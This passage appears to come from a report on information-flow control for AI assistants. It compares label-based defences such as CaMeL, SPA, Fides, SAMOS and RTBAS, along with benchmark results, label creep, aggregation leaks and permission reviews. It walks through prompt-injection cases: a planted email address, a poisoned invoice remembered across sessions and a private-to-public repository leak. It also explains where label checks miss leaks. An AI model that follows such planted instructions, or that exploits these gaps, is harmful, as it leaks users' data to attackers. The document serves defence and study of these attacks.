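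Suppose a user asks the assistant to tell Bob that a meeting is at three. The program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in it, and sends the message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot change these steps, but could post their own address as Bob's. The program would then send the message to the attacker.

CaMeL addresses this by attaching capabilities to every value in the program. These record where the value came from (Sources) and who may read it (Readers). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their capabilities. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would reject Bob's address because it came from the channel.

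CaMeL gives each value its own capabilities, so a program can handle a confidential file in one variable and a public file in another without restricting both. Its policies can also express conditions that simply comparing labels cannot. But Girrens and Wang point out that this makes CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing every tool's policy correctly, rather than on one uniform rule.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) restates CaMeL's design in a small formal language and proves noninterference for that language. Noninterference is a stronger property than explicit secrecy, but the proof does not cover CaMeL's own code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists machine-checked noninterference proofs and protection against leaks through execution time among the things a version for companies would still need.

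Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 of the others, the plan did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In most of the rest, CaMeL's policies blocked the plan. Their variant, which checks plans before they run, completed nine tasks that CaMeL did not. They attribute most such differences to conditions that CaMeL checks during the run, such as who may read a file. So at least some benign tasks failed because of confidentiality checks, although the results do not show whether those tasks should have been blocked.

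The variant, CaMeLoT, can also enforce rules about the order of steps in a plan. It converts the program into a map of possible steps, then runs a model checker, which is software that examines every path through the map. A rule might require an agent to get approval before it isolates a computer from the network, or to eventually resolve or escalate any incident ticket it opens. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The gap is unsurprising because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express. But the rules closely resemble the transition principles in the 2006 logic of contextual integrity, such as requiring a psychiatrist's approval before a disclosure or a notice to customers after one. An office could use the same method to require a lawyer's approval before an assistant emails anything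 from a deal folder.

### SPA and results kept for later

An assistant may store a result in one conversation and use it in a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent sends the payment to the stored account. Confidential material could also pass between conversations this way, as with the human resources officer whose assistant remembered the morning's investigation.

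SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, extends protection across such requests. For each request, a planning model writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. Software checks the labels throughout the plan before any of it runs. If the plan fails this check, the request ends and the model can't revise the plan.

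The check also covers secrets that affect which steps run. For a step *s* that uses the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, SPA calculates:

label(*s*) = *pc* ⊔ label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ)

Here ⊔ combines labels, and *pc* is the label of the decisions that determine whether the step runs. If the plan sends the supplier an update only when a confidential file contains no plan to drop the supplier, the sending step takes on that file's restrictions. SPA would reject the plan whichever branch would have run. This is Denning's method for handling implicit flows, and it works here because the software examines a program that a language model wrote, not the model itself.

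After a successful run, SPA stores each result's content, its label and a short description. When the next request arrives, the planning model receives only the descriptions of these results, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". If the new plan retrieves a result, the software restores its original label along with the content. A label never becomes less restrictive when a quarantined model processes the data, so a summary of a confidential file remains as restricted as the file.

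On AgentDojo, using GPT-5.4-nano, label checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% of 949 runs to none, but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The low attack rate without the checks shows that writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly every attack. Most of the drop in completed tasks came from the integrity rule, which rejects plans that pass untrusted data to a tool requiring trusted input. Roughly half of all runs ended in such a rejection.

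Girrens and Wang also split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests. In these conversations, the checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, and attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs, or about two. Girrens and Wang report two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan. When an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, SPA retrieved it 90% of the time with checks and 95% without them. Hiding stored content from the planning model therefore did little to stop the agent from finding it again. The attack was a weak test of delayed harm because it mainly targets what tools return during the current request.

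### One deal folder in three systems

In a hypothetical example, Ana asks an assistant to summarise the folder for the Fabrikam acquisition and email the summary to the rest of the deal team, Ben and Chris. All three may read the folder's price memo and legal report, but only Ana and Ben may read its staffing plan. The company treats all its internal files as trusted.

If Fides hides confidential content, its planning model receives variables instead of the three files. It asks the quarantined model for a summary, which gets the reader set:

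{Ana, Ben, Chris} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Chris} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

The planning model then proposes an email to Ben and Chris. The confidentiality rule blocks the email because Chris is not in the reader set. A planner with access to the labels could instead send Chris a summary of the other two files. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tests such a planner, called Prudentia, and reports that it completed more tasks than planners that were subject to the same policies but had no access to them.

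The result in Fides depends heavily on the policy. If the company allows any release from a trusted context, as Microsoft's sample rule does, the summary goes to Chris without a confirmation prompt. Hiding content is designed to stop attackers, but under that rule it can make an accidental leak more likely because it keeps the planning model's context trusted.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program that reads the folder, has the quarantined model summarise it and emails the result. The interpreter reads the files and marks the summary as readable only by the same two people. If the mail policy checks who may read the summary, it rejects the email just before sending, when the software has the lists of who can read each file and who is on the team.

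SPA checks the plan before opening the folder, so it cannot use the labels of individual files. It relies on the label the company gave the file tool's output and on the highest confidentiality level the mail tool may receive. If the mail tool isn't cleared for deal information, SPA rejects the plan even if Ben is the only recipient. If the tool is cleared, the staffing plan can reach Chris. The company could reduce this problem by providing a separate mail tool for each deal team, but would then have many tools to maintain.

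| | Fides | CaMeL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model plans | One step at a time | Before any tool runs | Once per request, before any tool runs |
| What the planning model sees | The request, results that are no more restricted than its context, and anything it reveals | The request, but no tool results | The request and descriptions of stored results |
| When software checks the rules | Before each tool call | Before each tool call | Before the plan starts |
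| Can secrets affect which steps run? | Yes | Depends on the version and its policies | Only where the labels permit it |
| Does the email to Ben and Chris go out? | No, unless the policy allows releases from a trusted context | No, if the mail policy checks readers | Depends on the mail tool's clearance, whoever the recipients are |

### Labels in products

By late 2026, developers could use products that supported labels, mostly as experiments. Much of this work uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as mailbox search, and a client, such as a coding assistant, calls them.

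MCP messages have a field named _meta for extra information. Microsoft uses it to attach labels to tool calls and results. One label can cover a whole message, or separate labels can cover its parts, so the text of a chat message can have its own reader set. Servers can also publish each tool's policy in the field. Clients that don't support labels can ignore them, which helps adoption but leaves labelled results unprotected in those clients.

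Microsoft's sample rule for chat messages covers a tool that posts to a Teams channel. If the context is untrusted, the rule works as follows:

1. The policy engine asks the Teams server for the channel's current members.
2. It subtracts the people in the message's reader set.
3. If nobody is left, it allows the post.
4. Otherwise, it asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access.

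Looking up the members at that moment avoids relying on an old list, although it cannot account for people who join later.

Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to GitHub's MCP server, and developers can turn them on with a setting. The labels mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the server's code only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces the rules. The page covers version 1.0.5, from 18 May 2026, and according to the page, the latest version no longer includes this package. GitHub may have moved the code rather than removed the feature.

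These labels would stop the GitHub attack from May 2025, in which an agent copied content from a private repository into a public one. They would not do much to prevent leaks between colleagues. If two teams each have a private repository that the other may not read, both repositories carry the same "private" label, so the label alone cannot stop an agent from copying content from one to the other. Preventing that would require reader sets, which Microsoft's format allows but GitHub's labels do not provide.

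GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a command window, has experimental support for information flow control behind a setting named FIDES_IFC. It keeps a running label for the context and enforces policies for selected GitHub tools. According to Microsoft, it doesn't yet cover all of those tools or support other MCP servers. For servers that don't provide labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the client and the server and adds labels. The gateway supports some of the tools that search Microsoft 365 mail and chats. For each new tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy.

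Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has included a version of Fides since release 1.3.0. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), published on 20 May, explains how it works. Developers label their data sources, and the framework updates the running label and checks it before each tool call. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables and sends them to a quarantined model. It can block a call that breaks a rule or ask a person to approve it.

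The framework's three confidentiality levels are public, private and "user identity", for personal details. Like GitHub's labels, these levels cannot keep two confidential matters separate. The framework automatically hides untrusted content, but not content that is confidential but trusted. An unlabelled tool is a bigger danger, because the framework treats its results as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a mail search tool, the assistant can post the contents of a confidential email publicly without breaking a rule. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled results should count as untrusted instead, but that change alone would not make them confidential.

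### SAMOS and labels for whole tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a coarser design called SAMOS. It labels tools instead of data because labelling every item in detail is difficult. For each tool, a developer or administrator rates the confidentiality of the data it reads and of the places it writes to as high or low. All tool calls pass through a gateway, which keeps one confidentiality level for the whole session. The only change the agent needs is a new address for its tools.

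Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the GitHub attack. When the agent reads the attacker's request in the public repository, the gateway marks the session as low. The gateway then blocks the agent when it tries to read a private repository. This stops the leak earlier than Fides would, since Fides allows the agent to read the private repository and blocks the later post. SAMOS could also block legitimate work, such as comparing a public bug report with private code.

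A single rating does not fit a tool that can read both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either making the tool report the level of each result or splitting it in two. Office search has the same problem on a larger scale, because one search tool may return both the canteen menu and a redundancy plan. For Ana's summary, SAMOS could establish that the deal folder is highly confidential, but its two levels could not distinguish Ben from Chris. The thesis presents a single case study and does not measure how many ordinary tasks the gateway would block.

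### What the tests measure

AgentDojo's attacks all involve planted instructions, so its security results measure how well a system resists prompt injection. They don't cover cases where an agent responds to an honest request by revealing confidential information to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy to resist, so they no longer distinguish good defences from weaker ones. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. In ELBA, the agent writes programs in a language whose rules restrict what the programs can do with labelled data. Every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with the policies turned off. When both systems enforced their policies, ELBA completed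 about twice as many benign tasks as CaMeL.

Zhou and colleagues then made the test harder by forcing the part of ELBA that reads untrusted data to follow the attacker's instructions. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. However, the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks with policies. With Opus 4.8, it completed 312 of 735 instead of 557. This test is better evidence for labels than one in which the model ignores the attack, because it shows what happens when the model's judgement fails completely.

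Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on office workflows and a standard set of attacks. These tests, too, focused mainly on attacks, and the researchers observed none that succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. The lead author works for a company that sells agent software.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary leakage because it measures whether private facts reach the wrong person without any prompt injection. Its system, FlowSeal, labels records by whose they are and checks every call that writes or shares something. It also uses a separate model to judge whether a draft reveals a protected record, so it does not rely on fixed rules alone. Across the tests, FlowSeal disclosed between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. In one test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, its leakage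 was zero, compared with 34.7% under PrivacyChecker, the structured privacy prompt. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of honest tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. But the recipients in these tests were deliberately trying to extract information, so the leak rates do not describe leakage when everyone acts in good faith.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) tests whether an assistant's stored memories reach the wrong audience. In 44 invented scenarios designed to cause such leaks, no forbidden fact entered the model's context, and the system withheld private material whenever it could not identify the audience. The test is small and covers only an access gate, so it does not track information after the model has read it.

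None of these evaluations measures how often a label-based agent leaks information when everyone is honest. Microsoft's example of Alex, Priya and Marco illustrates how labels would prevent such a leak, but it is not an experiment. Labels are still likely to help, because the confidentiality rule compares recipients with readers regardless of why the model chose those recipients, so it blocks honest mistakes as well as attacks. Costa and colleagues note that models can make harmful mistakes even when all their data is trusted.

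A fair test would therefore mainly measure how often the labels' reader sets match what people intended and how many useful messages the policies block. CI-Work's tasks could be a starting point, since each marks which entries a message should include and which it should withhold. But the benchmark does not use reader sets, so someone would first have to decide who may read each entry. Copying those decisions from CI-Work's answers would make the test too easy, because real access lists do not record which facts suit a particular message.

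## What labels block needlessly and what they miss

In Costa and colleagues' tests, enforcing label-based rules halved the share of AgentDojo tasks that a basic agent completed. Those tests mostly concerned untrusted content, but confidentiality labels can block ordinary work in the same way. One cause is label creep, in which restrictions build up as an assistant reads more, until it can share very little of what it writes.

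### How five documents leave one reader

Suppose Dana leads a team of eight and asks an assistant to write a progress note for the whole team. The search returns five documents, and the software intersects their reader sets one at a time.

| Document | Who may read it | Who may read text based on everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | All eight | All eight |
| Budget | Dana, Eli, Farah, Gus, Hana | Dana, Eli, Farah, Gus, Hana |
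| Notes from a customer call | Dana, Eli, Farah, Ivo | Dana, Eli, Farah |
| Recruitment messages | Dana, Farah, Jun | Dana, Farah |
| Eli's email about a deadline | Dana, Eli | Dana |

At least two people besides Dana may read each document, except the email, which only one other person may read. But nobody else may read all five, so the policy engine stops Dana from sending the note to anyone, even if the note only repeats the project plan, which the whole team can open.

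Broad searches make the problem worse. If a colleague may read 80% of Dana's files and the search picked *n* files at random, the colleague would stay in the reader set with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is about 33% for five files and 1% for twenty. Real searches return related files, which often have the same readers, so the set should shrink more slowly.

Dana could avoid the problem by naming the audience first, so that the assistant searches only what the whole team may read. That doesn't help if nobody knows the audience at the time of the search, for example if Dana forwards a private summary a week later. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) proposes a method for such cases that keeps only the labels of documents that influenced the answer.

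### Dropping documents the answer did not need

The method starts with an ordinary answer *y* to a request *x*, written from all the retrieved documents *C*. The software then considers a less restrictive label *L*′, such as "the whole team may read this". Let *C*′ be the documents that label permits, which in Dana's case is the project plan alone. The software accepts *L*′ if:

*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*′) ≤ λ

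Here λ is the loss the designer will tolerate, and *U* is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. If the model gives the *k* words of the answer probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(−1/*k*)

Suppose the words of Dana's note have an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.50 with all five documents and 0.48 with only the project plan. Perplexity rises from 2.00 to 2.08. With λ at 0.2, the value Siddiqui and colleagues used in one test, the software accepts the wider audience. If the note gives a deadline that appears only in Eli's email, the average might fall to 0.10. Perplexity would then be 10, and the software would try another label or leave the restriction in place.

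After accepting a label, the software discards the first answer and has the model write a second one from the permitted documents alone. This protects Eli's email even if the perplexity test was wrong, because the model did not have the email when it wrote the second answer.

However, Dana may get a different answer from the one the full search would have supported, and it may omit the deadline. The method also does not achieve noninterference, because the software looks at every document when it decides which ones to drop. A teammate who receives the note could infer that the restricted documents hardly affected it, though this is a small leak compared with quoting them.

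Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions. One uses retrieval augmentation, the usual arrangement in which the documents go into the model's context. The other uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which predicts each next word twice, once without the documents and once from similar passages in them, and mixes the two predictions:

*p* = γ *p*_documents + (1 − γ) *p*_model

The weight γ sets how much the documents count. Because the document part is separate, the software can recalculate it for each set of documents with little computation. The procedure needs only one additional call to the model.

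The nearest-neighbour version, which needs less computation, was much less accurate than the retrieval version. In a test with invented people's identity numbers and birth dates, each question came with 14 documents, all with different labels, which allows 2¹⁴ (16,384) combinations. The retrieval version found exactly the right labels for 86% of questions with both the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The nearest-neighbour version did so for 53% with the smaller model and 58% with the larger one. Asking the model which documents had mattered gave the right labels for only 2% and 13%, respectively.

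News articles were harder. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the retrieval version found it for 57% of those 647 with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. In 23% of the cases where the smaller model relaxed a label, it had dropped an article the answer needed. In a small set of conversations with a tool-using assistant, the label was relaxed in at least 17 of the 20 cases where this was possible.

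The models are old, and both of the more realistic tests used trust labels with only two levels. The sets of people allowed to read office documents overlap in many ways, so they look more like the test with 14 separate labels, where the search can require many calls to the model. The results also depended heavily on λ, and its best value differed between the identity numbers and the news articles, so an organisation would have to tune λ on its own documents.

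### Asking the user only when a rule is at stake

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply a similar selection to agents that use tools. Their system repeats these steps whenever the agent is about to act:

1. A screener decides which parts of the conversation and the tool results are relevant to the next step.
2. The software combines the labels of those parts.
3. It masks every part whose label the combined label does not cover.
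4. The model proposes a tool call, using what is left.
5. If the combined label breaks the rule for that tool, the software asks the user.

For Dana's note, a screener might select only the project plan. The software would then mask the other four documents and send the note without asking Dana. If the screener also selected Eli's email, the software would ask her before sending.

One version of the screener is a second language model that reads the whole history and lists the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output. This version analyses a draft of the next message, so the main model has to run twice.

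A screener's mistake cannot reveal a masked document, but it can leave the model without something it needs. Zhong and colleagues give up strict blocking of forbidden flows, because confidential data can reach people outside its reader set whenever the user approves. The screener's choice also depends on documents the model may never see, much as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method.

Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks to test accidental leakage, with no attacker. The tasks involve payments, flight bookings and shopping, and the agent's history already contains private data such as card numbers. Asking the user before every tool call produced unnecessary requests in 11 tasks. RTBAS reduced this to 3 tasks when it used the language model as a screener and 6 when it used attention scores. Both versions failed to ask in 4 tasks where the action did require private data. Masking prevents a leak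 in those cases, but an agent can't book a flight with a masked card number.

When users refused every approval request, RTBAS still completed 40% of tasks with the language model and 43% with attention scores. When they approved every request, it completed 83% and 75%, so about half of the tasks it could complete needed no approval. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, both versions took about twice as long as an unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

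RTBAS was also too restrictive. Without any attack, it completed only 22% or 33% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, depending on the screener. The test skipped any call that needed approval, and many of the tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on its contents. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without a person's confirmation.

### Approval as declassification

A person who approves a blocked message declassifies its contents for the recipients, so the protection depends on how carefully that person decides. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* warns of confirmation fatigue, in which frequent requests lead people to approve actions without considering them. Label creep makes this worse. If nearly every note Dana writes triggers a request, the request for the note that mentions a planned redundancy looks like all the others.

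The same paper suggests that a request should display the data's labels and origin, but it leaves the design to later work. For Dana, a useful request would show the note, list the teammates who cannot open one of its sources, and point out the sentence that came from Eli's email, because "Send this message?" alone gives her no reason to hesitate.

Software can supply the names by comparing lists. Identifying the sentence is harder, because the software must work out which source influenced which words. RTBAS attempts the easier task of telling the user which categories of private data a tool call would disclose. Someone might agree to share a card number to book a flight, but not a social security number. RTBAS's labels matched the correct categories exactly for 70% of calls when it used the language model and 57% when it used attention scores, so a request based on them would quite often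 list too much or too little.

Researchers can also measure how much an agent does without asking. *Optimizing Agent Planning* introduces two measures. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of actions in task *i* that need a person's approval:

approval load = Σ *v*ᵢ, summed over the completed tasks

TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with zero, one and four approvals, and fails the last. The approval load is 5, TCR@0 is 25% and TCR@1 is 50%.

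The table gives the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agent without labels asks before every consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment. The other agents ask only when an action fails a policy check.

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic label loop | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
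| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the planner with access to the labels and policies, had a larger advantage over Fides with the o4-mini model. Its approval load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for Fides, although it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

Some of Prudentia's advantage comes from combining approvals. If an email from outside contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. By design, Prudentia has no equivalent for confidentiality, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Dana might give the deadline to her team but not to a customer, so she would have to approve each message separately.

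A low approval load is a better sign of security against attackers than of confidentiality. The policies in these tests can allow any release from a trusted context, so an accidental leak between colleagues might not trigger an approval request. The measure also assumes that a person would approve every request in a successful task, so it doesn't test whether people notice the requests they should refuse.

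### An authorised release

Organisations sometimes release text based on confidential sources after reviewing the whole text. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it published a report on the risks of its AI models. The report included a review of the draft by one of those models, Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

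The review mostly praised the section it examined but made three criticisms. It also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about raising the risk rating for catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. The decision "was genuinely contested inside the company". When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it said it now assessed this risk as "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

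This was not a breach, because Anthropic asked for the review, called its criticisms fair and chose to publish it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also describes the review as an official part of the report. Publication also followed Anthropic's standing *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which provides for publishing risk reports online with redactions that protect sensitive details.

If the review had carried the reader sets of the Slack channels it drew on, a policy engine would have blocked publication, because the public can't read those channels. Someone at Anthropic would have needed the power to override that restriction. If an employee's assistant had put the same sentence about a contested rating in an email to a journalist, it would have broken a confidence. Both releases would have used the same sources and wording and told outsiders about the disagreement, but the company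 authorised only the publication.

### Why aggregation passes every check

Labels can restrict too much, but they also fail to stop leaks through aggregation, even when every label is correct. This failure follows directly from the rule for combining reader sets.

Let *a* be the person asking, and let *S*₁ to *S*ₙ be the reader sets of the documents the assistant retrieves. The assistant retrieves only documents that *a* may read, so *a* belongs to every one of these sets. Therefore:

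*a* ∈ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

The policy engine allows a message if all its recipients are in this intersection. An answer shown only to *a* always meets that condition, no matter how many documents it combines or what they reveal together.

The same argument applies to any group whose members may all read every source. All staff may read the director's calendar, the recruitment page and the seating plan, which together point to redundancies. The intersection of the three reader sets is still all staff, so the assistant could post its conclusion in a company-wide channel.

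Combining labels more strictly within the same system would not fix this. A combined label in Denning's lattice adds no restrictions of its own, so it cannot protect a secret that no single source contains. To protect such a secret, somebody has to write a separate rule about the combination of sources.

With *n* = 1, the proof also covers files that were hard to find before the assistant was introduced. If all staff may open an old complaints register, its reader set is all staff, and the label doesn't record that people used to need a reason to look for it.

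### Purpose and wrong labels

Reader sets also omit the purpose for which information was shared. The employee told the manager about medical treatment only to arrange shifts, and the message's reader set contains the two of them. When the manager asks for a draft appraisal, the check passes because the manager is in that set.

Labels could include purposes. Siddiqui and colleagues describe labels with more than one dimension, such as how reliable a document is and how recent. A label could similarly pair a reader set *S* with a set of permitted purposes *P*:

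(*S*₁, *P*₁) ⊔ (*S*₂, *P*₂) = (*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂, *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂)

The label on the message about treatment would permit only scheduling, so software could keep the message out of an appraisal. But someone would have to assign purposes to every message and establish the purpose of every request. Label creep would also get worse, because text that drew on one document permitted only for scheduling and another permitted only for appraisals would have no permitted purpose, and nobody could use it.

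All these checks depend on correct labels at the source. If a restructuring plan is on an open site and the software builds its reader set from the site's access list, the label will wrongly allow all staff to read the plan, and the policy engine will enforce that label. Models also make mistakes when they write labels, as the tests of Privacy Conductor showed. Zhong and colleagues found a similar limit in one AgentDojo case, where RTBAS did not track a possible prompt injection in text that the user had written and that was labeled as trusted.

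A system also needs a rule for content that has no label. RTBAS treats unlabelled content as public and trusted, while Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. The restrictive rule is safer, but in an office with years of unlabelled files it would block nearly everything at first.

A tool can also remove a label by accident. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that reads sent messages and labels them public. If a user sends themselves a private note and the agent reads it back, the second tool labels it public even though nobody decided to release it. To prevent this, office software would have to store labels with every saved draft, sent message and meeting summary.

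### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can reveal that a secret exists even if it protects the contents. After Microsoft fixed the Copilot mail bug, Copilot told the tester who asked about the invented "Project Bunny" that there was an internal reference to the project that it could not disclose. That reply does no harm when the person asking wrote the email. In a group chat about a real acquisition, it would reveal to every member that the project exists.

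The assistant could instead leave out restricted material without saying so, as Siddiqui and colleagues' method may do. The reader then cannot tell that the answer is incomplete. A manager might approve a supplier's contract because the assistant did not mention an investigation into that supplier.

Designers of military databases faced the same choice. If a database rejects a junior officer's record for a flight because a secret record of that flight already exists, the officer learns that there is a secret record. Some designs therefore store two versions, an accurate one for cleared users and a harmless cover story for everyone else. Few employers would want an assistant that gives staff false information about their own company, so offices will probably have to choose between withholding information without saying so and telling staff that something is missing.

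Sometimes readers are deliberately told that information has been withheld. In its published review, Claude told readers that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. The Next Web quotes Claude's view that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Readers learned that the incident existed and that Claude considered it important, but not what had happened.

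### Inference control

Database researchers have studied aggregation for decades, along with the related problem of inference, in which a user works out restricted information from permitted answers. Measures against both are called inference control.

Suppose a payroll assistant may give salary totals only for groups of at least five people. A user asks for the total for a team of eight and gets £412,000, then asks for the total without the team's head and gets £322,000. Both answers follow the rule, but the difference shows that the head earns £90,000. Database researchers call the second group, chosen to isolate one person, a tracker.

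One defence is to add small random errors to the totals. This suits statistics, but an assistant can't usefully add random errors to documents it quotes, such as a seating plan. Another defence is to classify a combination more strictly than its parts. For instance, a complete staff directory might be confidential even though its individual entries are not, because the full list reveals the organisation's size and structure. Software can enforce such a rule by limiting how many entries one person may retrieve. This defence works only for combinations that somebody has thought of in advance.

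A third defence is to record what each user has already received and refuse any answer that would complete a forbidden deduction. Two colleagues can defeat this by each asking for half the clues and pooling the answers. The Brewer–Nash model also bases access on what a person has read, but it keeps competing clients' information apart and does not check for deductions.

A refusal can itself let an employee complete the deduction. In the redundancy example, the employee's estimate was 46% after two clues and 77% after the third. A company might block any answer that would take the estimate past 50%. If it applied this rule only to teams it planned to cut, an employee who couldn't open the seating plan would know that the team was going to be cut. To avoid this, the company would have to apply the rule to every team, including those it didn't plan to cut, and many people would lose access to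 a document they need.

It is unclear whether anyone has built inference control into a working retrieval assistant. RTBAS, Siddiqui and colleagues' method, and the published designs of Fides and SPA all lack it. CaMeL may be the easiest published system to extend, because its policies can check the sources of each value. A policy could block text that draws on the calendar, the recruitment page and the seating plan together. But an employee who asked about each on a different day would still get all three answers, unless the system also kept a record of sources across requests.

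## Organisational rules and legal duties

Software can enforce a rule about purposes or risky combinations only after someone has written the rule. Organisations therefore need procedures for deciding who should have access to what, and the law settles part of that decision.

Microsoft publishes such procedures for Copilot and calls oversharing "one of the most common risks organizations encounter" when they deploy Copilot. Its current guide has three steps: repair existing oversharing, set defaults that stop it from returning, and meet regulations.

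### Reviewing permissions before deployment

A permission review changes who can open a file, so it protects the file from curious people as well as from assistants. Microsoft tells administrators to begin with reports that list sites with very large audiences, sites without an owner, and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's. The owner of each risky site then checks who has access, down to individual files if necessary, and removes company-wide links and people who don't need access.

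The review mainly requires staff time. If a company had 5,000 sites and each took half an hour, the review would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. Starting with the riskiest sites reduces this, and administrators can now disable overshared links in bulk, according to Sophie_Ke (2026), in *Latest enhancements for Copilot security, management, and analytics*. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, estimates two to four days for a pilot limited to 100 low-risk sites, and two to four weeks for full deployment for customers with its more expensive licences.

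Many organisations skip a permissions review or do only part of one. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a September survey by Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365. Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools. The article's summary applies this figure to organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365, but its text applies it to all respondents. Syskit surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these organisations, 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data.

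Syskit benefits if reviews look neglected, but the respondents were responsible for governance, so they had reason to describe their own work favourably. They were more confident than they could justify, since 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data but only 4% could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour.

The published results don't show whether reviews prevent leaks. In the past two years, 39% of the organisations had confirmed an incident linked to misconfigured or excessive access, but Poireault does not compare organisations that had done a review with those that had not. The incidents also did not necessarily involve AI. The Australian government trial offers better, though still indirect, evidence because its evaluators traced leaks mainly to organisations that had not checked their storage first.

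Some sites have no owner to review them, and 47% of Syskit's respondents named ownerless teams, groups and sites as a key concern. A review that ends on launch day also goes out of date, because it misses any tools staff connect or agents they build afterwards. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey of over 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, a business research firm. It found that 64% had tried to build their own agent, and nearly all of those had succeeded. About half of those who succeeded said their agents could reach employee or HR data.

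### Hiding sites from search

Microsoft recommends hiding the riskiest sites until reviews are finished. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of a budgeting site whose owner never set proper permissions because few people knew about it. A marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets and receives information from the site. An administrator can effectively restore the site's practical obscurity by hiding it. The same question then returns nothing from the site, although the specialist could still open the files by going there directly.

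Microsoft has offered three controls that are easy to confuse:

| Control | Who can open the files | What Copilot can find |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | No change | Up to 100 approved sites, plus files the user owns, has used recently or has received directly |
| Restricted Content Discovery | No change | Everything the user may open, except on the hidden sites |
| Restricted Access Control | Only members of named groups | On a restricted site, only what those members may open |

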